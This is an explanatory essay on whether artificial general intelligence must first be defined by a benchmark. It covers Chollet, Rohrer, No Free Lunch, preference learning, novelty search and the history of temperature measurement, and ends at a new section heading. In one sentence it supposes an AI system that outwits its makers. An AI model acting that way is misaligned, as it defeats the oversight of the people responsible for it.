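# Defining artificial general intelligence by a performance measure, and whether a goal can be approached without a benchmark

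## The argument that AGI needs a performance measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above the human level. A program that plays chess or reads X-rays has a single skill, whereas an AGI would have something like the full human range. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that in 2010 DeepMind became the first company to make AGI a business goal, and that OpenAI followed five years later. Researchers disagree about what would count as having built one. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova recalls a panel discussion of when AGI would arrive, in which one speaker thought it might never happen and another thought it already had.

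Two people can disagree that widely about the same machines only if they judge them by different standards. A performance measure is a rule that scores or ranks a system by what it does, regardless of how it does it. A benchmark is a performance measure with fixed tasks, a scoring rule and a level to compare against. Some researchers think the pursuit of AGI needs such a measure from the start, and some think AGI will not be achieved by accident while people argue about how to measure it. Together, these views form an argument about how the field should proceed.

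Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Few people noticed the paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level ability, under the working title "Real AI". Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he "didn't love it tremendously", and he still finds the word "general" awkward because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The name caught on anyway. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes this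 to researchers who felt that projects like the chess machine Deep Blue had narrowed their field and who wanted to return to its original goal.

### The premises and who holds them

Set out in full, the argument has three premises, a conclusion and a rider:

1. To pursue a goal deliberately, one must be able to tell whether a step brings it nearer.
2. Only an objective measure can tell one this, that is, a measure that gives the same verdict whoever applies it.
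3. AGI will not arise unless somebody pursues it.
4. So nobody will reach AGI until somebody has specified it by an objective measure.
5. "Does everything humans can do", the usual description of the goal, is not yet such a measure.

The pieces come from different people, and some who hold one of them reject another.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) opens by saying that deliberate progress towards more intelligent machines requires "an appropriate feedback signal", meaning a way to compare two systems with each other and with people. Chollet wants a definition of intelligence that could serve as "an objective function", the quantity that an optimisation procedure tries to raise or lower. He suggests that AI has succeeded at narrow tasks perhaps because only there could researchers define the goal precisely and measure how close they were. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest,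 and the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles each gave rival teams a shared target, and the field advanced quickly on both.

That history is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. Narrow tasks are easier to measure, but they may also be easier to do, and if so, that could explain the progress credited to measurement. Chollet qualifies the claim with "perhaps", which is about the right level of confidence.

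Chollet more firmly rejects the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Chollet objects that this relies on judges who have no clear definition of intelligence themselves. Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' remarks into questions, gives his objection some support, since it convinced some users that it understood them.

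ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, repeats his sentence about the feedback signal almost word for word. Its *ARC-AGI Series* adds that one popular definition of AGI, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, is a useful goal but an "incorrect measure of intelligence". With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at any particular task, so ARC Prize prefers to ask whether a system learns as efficiently as people do.

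The link between a measure and a goal is the subject of Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*. Rohrer, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, starts from two questions that outsiders put to AGI researchers, what they are trying to do and how they will know when they have done it. The honest answer, he says, is that they do not yet know. "A benchmark implies a goal", in his words, and it contains a criterion of success even if nobody has written the criterion down. He asks for seven properties:

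- fitness: success on the benchmark solves the right problem
- breadth: success takes a wide range of problem-solving ability
- specificity: the result is a quantity
- low cost
- simplicity: someone with a high-school education could follow a description of it
- range: it gives meaningful results for primitive and advanced systems alike
- task focus: it scores performance and favours no particular method

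Fitness is easy to miss, even though it sounds too obvious to mention. Rohrer gives the example of a company that cares about safety and judges itself by the number of injuries its staff report. By that measure, the company would do best if nobody worked.

However, Rohrer does not conclude that researchers must specify AGI first. He proposes that they choose a benchmark that gives a direction, let each group improve its score, and allow the end goal to emerge from these local efforts. That would let them move towards something "currently beyond our capacity to visualize or articulate". He would also rather have several useful benchmarks now than wait for one that everybody accepts. In a later version of the paper, *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), Rohrer says only that measuring progress "can be difficult" without accepted methods of evaluation. One can therefore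 believe in benchmarks and still reject the fourth step of the argument.

Others also support the claim that AGI will not arrive unless people pursue it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then at Meta, mocked the hope that one could train gigantic models to make predictions and "somehow AI will emerge". ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* reports that he thought such methods "necessary but not sufficient". His view is similar to the third premise but not the same. He objected to the design of language models of the GPT-3 generation, and a better benchmark would not have answered that objection.

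The physicist David Deutsch (2019) accepts something close to the third premise but denies the second. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that adding one predetermined function after another to a program will never make it general. But he does not think a measure would help, because an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. On his account, chess programs improved as programmers confined them more tightly to lines of play that lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play or invent a better game. Since it would choose and revise its own objectives, he argues that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped".

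One could object that Deutsch confuses a system's aims with the measure used by the people who study it. A school can examine its pupils without deciding what they will do with their lives. His partial answer is that testing may damage a developing AGI just as it can damage a child's education. Progress since 2019 is harder to reconcile with his view, because developers have made their models much broader using the technique he wanted them to drop. According to Kahn, by March 2026 these models could outperform most people in mathematics and factual recall. They were still worse than the average person at learning from experience, which is closer to what Deutsch has in mind.

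A more practical doubt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *What is AGI?* points out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars long before they had precise definitions of either. It still offers four possible tests of AGI, in rough order of difficulty: convincing half the judges in a half-hour conversation that the machine is human, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree, and doing economically important jobs. It leans towards the jobs test, but only for now, because of what happened with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines went on to beat every human champion but could do little else, so chess results, though objective, did not measure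 general intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes the condition about "everything humans can do", but it is loosely defined. Legg's own version is "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and Kahn asks which things and which people. Mitchell observes that the scope has also shifted with the technology. When robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, the common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world, and "everything" shrank to mental tasks and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to bring some order by grading systems on a scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", but as Scientific American notes, they named neither the tasks to use nor a way to establish the human level for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, argues that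 with definitions this loose, the criteria move each time a machine masters a task that once seemed to need a human mind, and nobody can say how far away AGI is.

### The sceptic's use of the same premises

A sceptic can instead use these premises to argue that there is little point in fearing superhuman AGI. If nobody can build AGI without a measure, and no measure of superhuman intelligence is possible, then nobody will build a superhuman AGI.

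The case that no definition is possible starts from IQ tests. They sort ordinary people reasonably well, but among the very highest scorers the link between score and achievement weakens. People who agree on who is fairly bright would never agree on a list of the brightest. And a score that describes people well when nobody is trying to raise it would describe them badly once somebody bred or trained them for it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value when people aim at it.

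The sceptic thinks testing works no better. Past data can be used only where somebody eventually learns the right answer. One can check whether a program spotted a tumour, but not whether an untried treatment would have saved a patient who died. A simulation could supply the missing answers, but simulating living things takes too much computation. A few nanoseconds of a single gene's activity can occupy a supercomputer for days. The candidate would therefore have to be tested in the real world, where somebody would have to give it money and materials before it had proved anything.

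People who worry about AGI reply that their worry never depended on a definition. They can expect trouble from a system that outwits its makers even if they cannot say exactly what intelligence is. They add that developers care about what a system achieves and use test scores only as a measurable proxy for it. The speed of an aircraft is likewise only a proxy for journey time, yet aeroplanes did make journeys shorter. Trials in the real world cost money, but social media companies already let their algorithms learn from live users. Nor is the lack of a proper test a reason to worry less, because people may well release a system untested.

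Some add that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, defines "intelligent" exactly. But no computer could ever run AIXI, so the sceptic can fairly object that nobody can use this definition. Rohrer would agree, because he thinks a benchmark that cannot be computed has no practical value.

The worriers have the stronger argument about danger, but their reply concedes something. It removes the need for a definition, but developers who select for achievement still need feedback to tell a better system from a worse one. The sceptic relies heavily on the premise that AGI cannot arise unless someone pursues it, and gives no support for it. If that premise is true, the lack of a measure prevents AGI, but if it is false, the lack of a measure means that AGI could arrive without anyone recognising it, which makes the sceptic's best point a reason for alarm.

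### Four jobs for a measure

A measure has at least four uses, though both sides speak of it as if it had only one. The everyday case of a nurse who moves to Lisbon and starts to learn Portuguese shows how much these uses can differ.

She aims to do her work and live her life in Portuguese, whatever a patient or landlord says to her. No list of phrases could cover everything she would need, but any Portuguese colleague would recognise her success after a few weeks on the ward. Deutsch accepts that AGI could be recognised in this way, since he expects that "we'll know an AGI when we see one".

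Her teacher, meanwhile, notices that their conversations last longer before she slips into English. This is a progress signal, meaning any evidence, numerical or not, that one attempt is nearer the goal than another. A good test of success can be a poor guide to progress. Rohrer criticizes the Turing test for this reason, since a pass-or-fail result is of little use for systems nowhere near passing. He suggests grading machines against people of different ages instead. Deutsch doubts that finer grading would fix the test. He says a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer is not necessarily any closer to being a person.

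The nurse uses a flashcard program that marks each answer right or wrong, and her memory adjusts to the marks. The counterpart in AI is the training objective, the quantity that a learning algorithm adjusts a system to improve. For a language model, it may be accuracy in predicting the next word. A training objective has to be automatic and take little computation, because the algorithm uses it an enormous number of times. It can also be far from the goal. The nurse may get every card right and still not understand a patient who mumbles. Chollet borrows the term "objective function" from training, but he uses it to ask for a guide to researchers' progress. In the same paper, he warns that optimising for a single metric encourages shortcuts in everything the metric leaves out. Models that win contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, often fail on real versions of the same problems.

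Finally, the hospital pays for her lessons until she passes a certain exam. This is a stopping rule, a condition for deciding when the goal has been reached. Both parties must be able to check its threshold, because money depends on it. OpenAI and Microsoft needed such a rule too, since their agreement covered OpenAI's models up to but not including AGI. According to press reports that Kahn cites, their 2023 contract set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check whether that threshold has been met, but it wouldn't help an engineer choose between two designs.

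Someone can also say that a stopping rule has been met without believing that the goal has been reached. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, how soon an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars, which was Fridman's test for AGI. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that nobody had said the company must keep its value. Later in the conversation he said the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were zero.

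The argument has a gap between measuring progress and defining success. Its first two premises are about telling whether a step brings the goal nearer, but its conclusion is that somebody must specify AGI, which means saying what counts as success. That conclusion doesn't follow, since the nurse's teacher can hear her improve without being able to define fluency. To close the gap, a defender would have to add that a signal of progress is reliable only if it derives from a definition of the end point. Chollet comes close to saying this when he calls for definitions that act as a "North Star". Rohrer has to deny it, because he would let the end point emerge from the benchmark.

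## Whether a goal can be approached without a benchmark

Whether a signal of progress must come from a definition of the end point depends partly on how much feedback a search needs. A combination lock with six dials of ten positions each gives almost none. It opens on one setting in a million and does nothing on the rest, so a thief who tries the settings in turn needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If the lock is worn and clicks whenever a single dial is in the right place, the thief needs at most 60. The test of success is the same for both locks, but the clicks shorten the search, and the thief can use them without knowing the combination.

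This supports the first premise of the argument, that deliberate pursuit needs some way to tell whether a step helps. The second premise is that this requires an objective measure. A click is objective, but weaker signals can also guide a search, and an objective measure sometimes doesn't help.

### Searching with no information

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, worked out what happens when a search starts with no information about its problem. They imagine a finite set of candidates and a function f that gives each candidate a cost. A search algorithm takes the candidates it has tried so far, with their costs, and picks a new one to try. After m trials it has a list of costs, d. The theorem compares any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, by adding up over every function f that could exist:

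Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Over all possible problems, the two algorithms obtain any given list of results equally often. If one does better on some problems, it does worse on others, and the gains and losses cancel.

To see why, suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, each either good or bad, which gives eight equally likely worlds. If an engineer tests A and finds it good, four worlds remain. B is good in two of them and C is good in two, so the test gives no reason to try one before the other. Whatever rule the engineer follows, the next design is as likely to be bad as good.

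Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that always steps uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always steps downhill. This is because almost all of these landscapes are noise, in which the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next.

The theorem doesn't prove that nobody can find a goal without specifying it, because the algorithms it covers do have a specified goal and receive an exact score for every candidate they try. They still do no better than chance because they lack any knowledge of how candidates relate to each other, for instance that similar designs tend to perform similarly. Wolpert and Macready express this knowledge as a probability P(f) for each function, and the chance of a given result becomes the sum of P(d | f, m, a) × P(f) over all functions. An algorithm does well if it suits the functions that are likely to come up. They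 add that a problem's structure helps only if the searcher knows it and builds it into the algorithm, as researchers have done over many years for the problem of finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

The theorem also does not make practical search hopeless, since the problems people face are not a random draw from all possible functions. It counts only the number of candidates tried, not how long each takes to test. In *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian call such theorems "absolutely infuriating" and complain about how badly people understand them.

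The theorem partly supports the argument about AGI and partly weakens it. It rules out a search that uses no information about the goal, as the first premise would suggest. But the information doesn't have to be a score. Some of it can be in the searcher's choice of where to look, and a researcher who has learned something about how minds or learning algorithms work may manage with a poor score or none.

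### Ranking in place of scoring

Suppose an engineer has 64 designs and a judge who can say which of two designs is better but cannot score either one. The engineer can still find the best design, without a scale, by running a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one design, so only the best is left after 63 comparisons.

The judge has to be consistent. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on the draw. Random mistakes also add up over the six rounds the best design has to survive. If the judge picks the better of two designs nine times in ten, the best design survives all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Judging each match up to three times and taking the majority raises this to about 84% if her mistakes are independent, and requires at most 189 comparisons. The engineer still does not learn whether the winner is excellent or only the least bad of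 64 failures.

With enough comparisons, one can even recover a scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write as a formula. A program controlled a simulated robot, and a person watched pairs of clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or judged the two incomparable. A second program, the reward predictor, learned to score each moment of behaviour so that the preferred clips had higher totals. Training the first program to raise those totals led to new behaviour and new clips to compare.

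If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap in their ratings. In the formula the researchers used, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a far better clip has only a 95% predicted chance of being chosen.

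One of the robots was a single hopping leg. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could do a backflip, land upright and do another, though nobody had written a formula for a backflip. Christiano and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, so the standard was their own idea of a good backflip. With 800 comparisons, they taught a running robot to move forward on one leg.

They also tried the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robot tasks, the program did nearly as well after about 700 comparisons as programs trained on the score. With 1,400 comparisons from an automatic judge that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, it did slightly better than they did. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human judges, the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game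 are confusing.

The judges also had to keep judging throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, these captured only part of what people wanted. A program learning the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

Developers have since applied learning from comparisons to chatbots, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. But it is a counterexample to the second premise as stated, because people reached a goal that nobody had specified by an objective measure. The program was increasing a number throughout, as a defender of the premise could point out, but that number came from the judgments, and the researchers didn't need it before they started.

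The harder problem is whether people can judge which AI system is nearer to AGI as easily as they can judge a backflip. Anyone can judge a backflip in two seconds, but if one system is better at mathematics and another learns faster from its mistakes, a judge may have no answer to which is nearer to AGI. Christiano and colleagues left pairs out of their data when the judge could not compare them. Such pairs could be the usual case among candidates for AGI. If so, a ranking would cover only the pairs in which one system is at least as good as the other in every way that matters.

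### Searching without the objective

A comparison still points roughly towards the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) removed the goal from the search altogether. It used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate programs, select some as parents and make altered copies of them. The parents are usually the candidates with the highest fitness, a score for how close each one comes to the objective.

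Fitness can mislead a search because the route to a goal may lead away from it at first. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the tube, and to get free you have to push them together, which looks like getting more stuck. They call a problem deceptive if following the objective leads a reasonable search into dead ends like this.

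Their alternative, novelty search, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with a population of small, simple neural networks.
2. Run each network and record its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the researchers recorded only where it stopped.
3. Calculate how novel each behaviour is, as its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ to μₖ are those neighbours.
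4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its novelty is above a set threshold.
5. Use the most novel networks as parents of new ones, with random changes that sometimes make the networks larger, and go back to step 2.
6. Throughout, check whether any network has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

The maze robot had six sensors for the distance to the walls and four that worked as a compass towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal in a straight line. The rest of the algorithm was identical. A further version chose parents at random. Each maze had dead ends near the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to move a long way from the goal before it could reach it. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

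| Maze | Selecting for novelty | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Both searches always solved the medium maze, but the search for novelty took about 18,000 trials on average and the search for closeness to the goal took about 56,000. In the hard maze, the search for closeness did no better than chance.

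A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, with distance walked as the objective. Falling as far forward as possible earns a decent score but doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search also favoured new ways of falling at first, but once it had used up the simple ones, only robots that stayed up for a while counted as new. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance covered 6.8 metres.

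In this paper, Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to infer that novelty search is "better", and they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to refine it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) proposes that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved". *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) is bolder and extends the idea to science funding, education and most of modern life. It calls it a "seductive illusion" that great achievements come from measuring improvement towards an ambitious goal, and it recommends playful exploration and openness to lucky finds.

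Mazes and walking robots are weak evidence for a claim about whole societies. People also reach ambitious goals that they set in advance, such as landing on the Moon within a decade. A more defensible version of the claim, already in the 2011 paper on mazes, is that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write an objective that rewards the steps leading to it. If the steps are already known, an objective can work well. On this version, AGI is a bad candidate for a benchmark because it is so ambitious. Chollet holds nearly the opposite view, that researchers need a feedback signal to reach it.

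One reply is that the objective in the maze was a poor one. If the search had rewarded robots for reducing their distance to the goal along the corridors, instead of in a straight line through the walls, the dead ends would not have misled it. But calculating that distance requires already knowing the route, and nobody knows the route to AGI.

Somebody also has to choose the measure of novelty, which Lehman and Stanley accept "must be fitted to the domain". They recorded where each robot stopped, and the goal was a place to stop, so this choice hinted at what mattered. When they recorded only each robot's distance from the goal, so that stopping at very different places could count as the same behaviour, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. But the hint didn't have to be exact. The method worked as well when they recorded 200 points along each robot's path instead of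 only the last one, and it could still work with a very coarse map of the stopping places.

The maze without its outer walls is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find AGI by searching for novelty. Once robots could wander off into empty space, they always had somewhere new to stop, so they no longer had to learn to get round walls to be novel. Similarly, a program that writes text can produce endless new strings that nobody wants. Some further restriction would have to rule those out, as the outer walls kept the robots out of the empty space.

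Finally, novelty search can work without an objective to guide it, but its users still need a person or a test to recognise a solution. Without the check in step 6, a run would reach the exit and keep looking for new places to stop.

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AGI is a poor target because talk of it makes it harder for the field to set productive goals. It recommends more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and approaches, and including more people in choosing them. These would still be objectives of the kind Stanley and Lehman distrust, but there would be many smaller ones instead of a single distant one.

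### Measuring temperature before anyone could define it

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists improved the concept of temperature and its measurement together. People began with sensations of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expand and contract roughly in step with those sensations, and they built thermoscopes, which have no numerical scale and show only which of two things is warmer.

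Scientists first trusted the thermoscope because its readings agreed with what they felt, but the two soon conflicted. Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that a thermoscope shows a cave is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels warmer in winter. Scientists trusted the thermoscope over their own sensations.

To put numbers on thermometers, scientists needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by private standards "without any agreement or reference to one another", a passage quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book. In 1776 even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, which had seemed a natural choice of fixed point, and the Royal Society in London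 appointed a committee to deal with the problem. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the Genevan scholar Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at a standard pressure was more reliable than the boiling water.

Thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could still disagree between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, the NYU notes report that the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26 when the mercury one reads 50. At most one of these fluids can expand evenly with temperature. Finding out which, if any, does would require a thermometer already known to be accurate.

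In the nineteenth century the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when he varied the density of the air. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air without first having to define what he was measuring, though, as Granados Mateo notes, it did not prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature.

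Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use that to correct the first. If the second premise had applied to temperature, scientists would have had to wait for an objective measure before making progress, and would never have obtained one.

AI researchers could borrow Regnault's test by building several versions of a benchmark, with different tasks meant to draw on the same ability, and checking whether the versions rank systems in the same order. This requires no definition of intelligence. Matching rankings would not show that the benchmark measures intelligence, but if the rankings differ, the benchmark can hardly be measuring anything.

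Philosophers disagree about what such agreement shows. Chang argues that progress in measurement can't mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can inspect the true temperature independently of the instruments. Isaac thinks this concedes too much, because he sees evidence of something stable in the world when methods that rest on different theories arrive at the same precise number. His example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Physicists reached similar values from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, the electric charge of the electron and the blue of the sky. If quite different tests of general intelligence ever converged like that, we would have reason to think the phrase refers to a single quantity, but if they kept diverging, it might refer to several.

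The comparison with temperature has limits. In the NYU notes' figures, the three fluids give different values for the gap between two temperatures, but the same answer about which is higher. (Water below 4°C is an exception because it shrinks as it warms.) Scientists therefore had a shared ranking long before they had a scale, and it is not clear that AI researchers have one. Developers also train AI systems to get high scores, whereas nobody was altering water to get a high reading.

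### Problems that change as one works on them

Temperature turned out to have a satisfactory definition, but for some problems, people only learn what would count as a solution while solving them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, called these ill-structured problems in his 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply the test. Proving a theorem in a formal system comes close to being well structured.

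Simon's main example of the other kind is an architect designing a house. The clients have a budget and some wishes, but these don't provide a test for identifying the right design. The architect begins with a rough plan, which raises questions nobody had asked, such as how to heat a large living room. The answers lead to new requirements and sometimes to a change of plan. At any moment, the architect is working on a smaller problem with a fairly clear test, and the problem as a whole gains structure as the work goes on.

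Simon did not think the two kinds of problem were sharply distinct. He argued that much of the effort in solving problems goes into structuring them, and that a machine could do this part too. In his view, it is normal for difficult work to begin without a test. Rohrer's proposal, to let the end goal emerge as researchers improve on local benchmarks, is close to what Simon's architect does, but the architect has the advantage of clients who can look at the drawings and say whether they would like to live there.

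In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described a harder kind of problem in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called problems such as poverty and street crime "wicked", unlike the paving and sewer problems that earlier planners had solved. Wicked problems have no definitive formulation, because how one states the problem depends on which solution one has in mind. A planner who defines poverty as a lack of jobs looks to the economy, while one who defines it as a lack of skills looks to the schools. Solutions can be better or worse, but never simply correct. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, so a planner can always try to do better and stops only when money, time or patience runs out.

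AGI has some features of a wicked problem. Somebody who thinks it means doing people's jobs will work on a different problem from somebody who thinks it means learning as efficiently as a child. But Rittel and Webber also held that every attempt at a wicked problem has lasting consequences, so planners can't experiment freely. They can't build a motorway through a neighbourhood just to see how it works. AGI research differs in this respect, because a developer can train a model, dislike the result and delete it, at least as long as nobody has put it to use.

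Progress toward a goal is possible without a rule for deciding when the goal has been reached. People can know that a city has less poverty than it had ten years ago even if they would never agree on when to declare the problem solved. They may also disagree about whether there has been progress if one group looks at incomes and another at housing.

### When partial progress does not show

Each case so far has had some sign of improvement along the way. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest that AGI may not have one. They think there are reasonable tests for human-level AGI, such as getting a university degree in the same way as a human student, but they know of no good test for partial progress toward it.

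Their explanation starts from what they call cognitive synergy, the idea that human-level intelligence depends on several parts working together. They illustrate it with an imaginary AGI that has ten essential components. It has human-level ability with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and may be able to do hardly anything with six or seven. They stress that nobody has a list of the essential components and that the real situation is bound to be less neat.

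This alone would make progress hard to see. They also assume that, for any particular task, some simpler program does better than six of the ten components would. They call this version of the idea "tricky" cognitive synergy. A component that has to cooperate with nine others needs more flexibility than one built for a single job, and is harder to make. In their work on OpenCog, a project to build an AGI out of interacting parts, they found that fitting a process into the whole usually took more effort than building a similar one to run alone.

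If both assumptions hold, a half-built AGI will lose every intermediate test to a narrow program designed for that test. Goertzel and Wigmore mention tests of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, and learning a video game from experience. Some researchers think each of these addresses the core problem, while others expect somebody to pass it with a trick. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results".

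The lock at the start of this section gives an idea of how much testing that would take. Suppose each of the ten components has 100 possible designs. If a developer can test each component separately, 1,000 tests are enough. If nothing works until all ten are right, there are 100¹⁰ combinations, or a hundred billion billion, which is too many to search by trial and error. The developer would need a theory to predict which designs fit together, and would have to rely on confidence in that theory instead of results.

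Under Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis, a project would have little to show whether it was on the right path or the wrong one, so a funder could not use the hypothesis to tell which path a project was on. To their credit, they say that they have proved nothing and would welcome a good measure.

Readers of the essay suggested solutions. Russell Wallace proposed using many different tasks together, since no single task can measure generality. Goertzel replied that someone would have to decide how much each task counts, and that different weights would put different systems first. Richard Loosemore wanted to see a system's history, so that a coffee-making machine would count only if it had learned the skill step by step. Goertzel thought a developer could fake this too, by building the finished skill and revealing it gradually. Josh Jordan asked why the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest,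 could not serve as a measure that nobody could game. Goertzel thought small gains there would come from minor adjustments to existing methods, and only very large gains would mean much.

Wallace's suggestion looks better now than it did in 2011. A trick for one test rarely helps with a hundred unrelated ones, and even if people disagree about how to weight the tasks, a system that improves on nearly all of them will score higher under most weightings. What has happened since also fits poorly with the picture of ten components. Kahn noted that the models of March 2026 were weak at learning from experience. If that is one of the essential components, a system can evidently do a great deal while being poor at it. Goertzel and Wigmore could still answer that such a model is a very large collection of narrow skills and not a partly finished AGI. Settling that would require knowing what a finished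 AGI contains, and their argument began with the difficulty of knowing this.

### A direction without a border

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared pursuing AGI to driving toward a place that has vague borders but lies in a clear direction. Someone who sets out from Hamburg for the Alps has to go south but doesn't need to know exactly where the Alps begin. People who disagree about whether they begin at the first foothills or the first glacier will still take the same road for most of the journey.

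The comparison assumes that the direction is clear, which Goertzel and Wigmore doubt. It also works less well near the destination. Once the driver reaches the foothills, she can't tell whether she has arrived just by knowing that she is heading south, and if she keeps going she will end up on the plains of northern Italy. Two people who agreed on the route from Hamburg may now disagree about where to stop. Similarly, disputes over whether AGI has arrived are likely to be worst when systems are close enough to it for the differences between definitions to matter.

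Of the four uses of a measure, people pursuing a goal need only the progress signal along the way. That signal can be a comparison or a judgment, and they can replace it with a better one as they go, so the second premise of the argument is too strong. They will also want to recognise the goal when they reach it, but they don't need a formula for that. A training objective is necessary only if an algorithm is pursuing the goal, and even then the objective can be quite different from the goal, as the reward predictor's numbers were from anybody's idea of a backflip. People need a stopping rule, with a definite threshold, only if they have made something else depend on reaching the goal, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their contract.

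## Whether AGI could arise without being specified

The argument's third premise is that AGI will not arise unless somebody pursues it. People often say more loosely that AGI won't appear by accident, but "by accident" can mean at least three things. AGI could arise without optimisation, the way a shuffled pack of cards could come out in order. It could be a side effect of optimising for something else, as when a breeder selects dogs for herding and gets dogs that also learn tricks quickly. Or developers could produce it by training systems on a proxy and keeping the versions that score best on benchmarks, although nobody has specified AGI.

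Without optimisation, the premise that AGI is very unlikely to arise unless someone specifies it is true but not very interesting. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as a 125-character sentence, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Nobody in this debate expects to find a mind by drawing bits at random. They disagree about what optimisation can produce when its target is something other than AGI.

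### Evolution as a precedent

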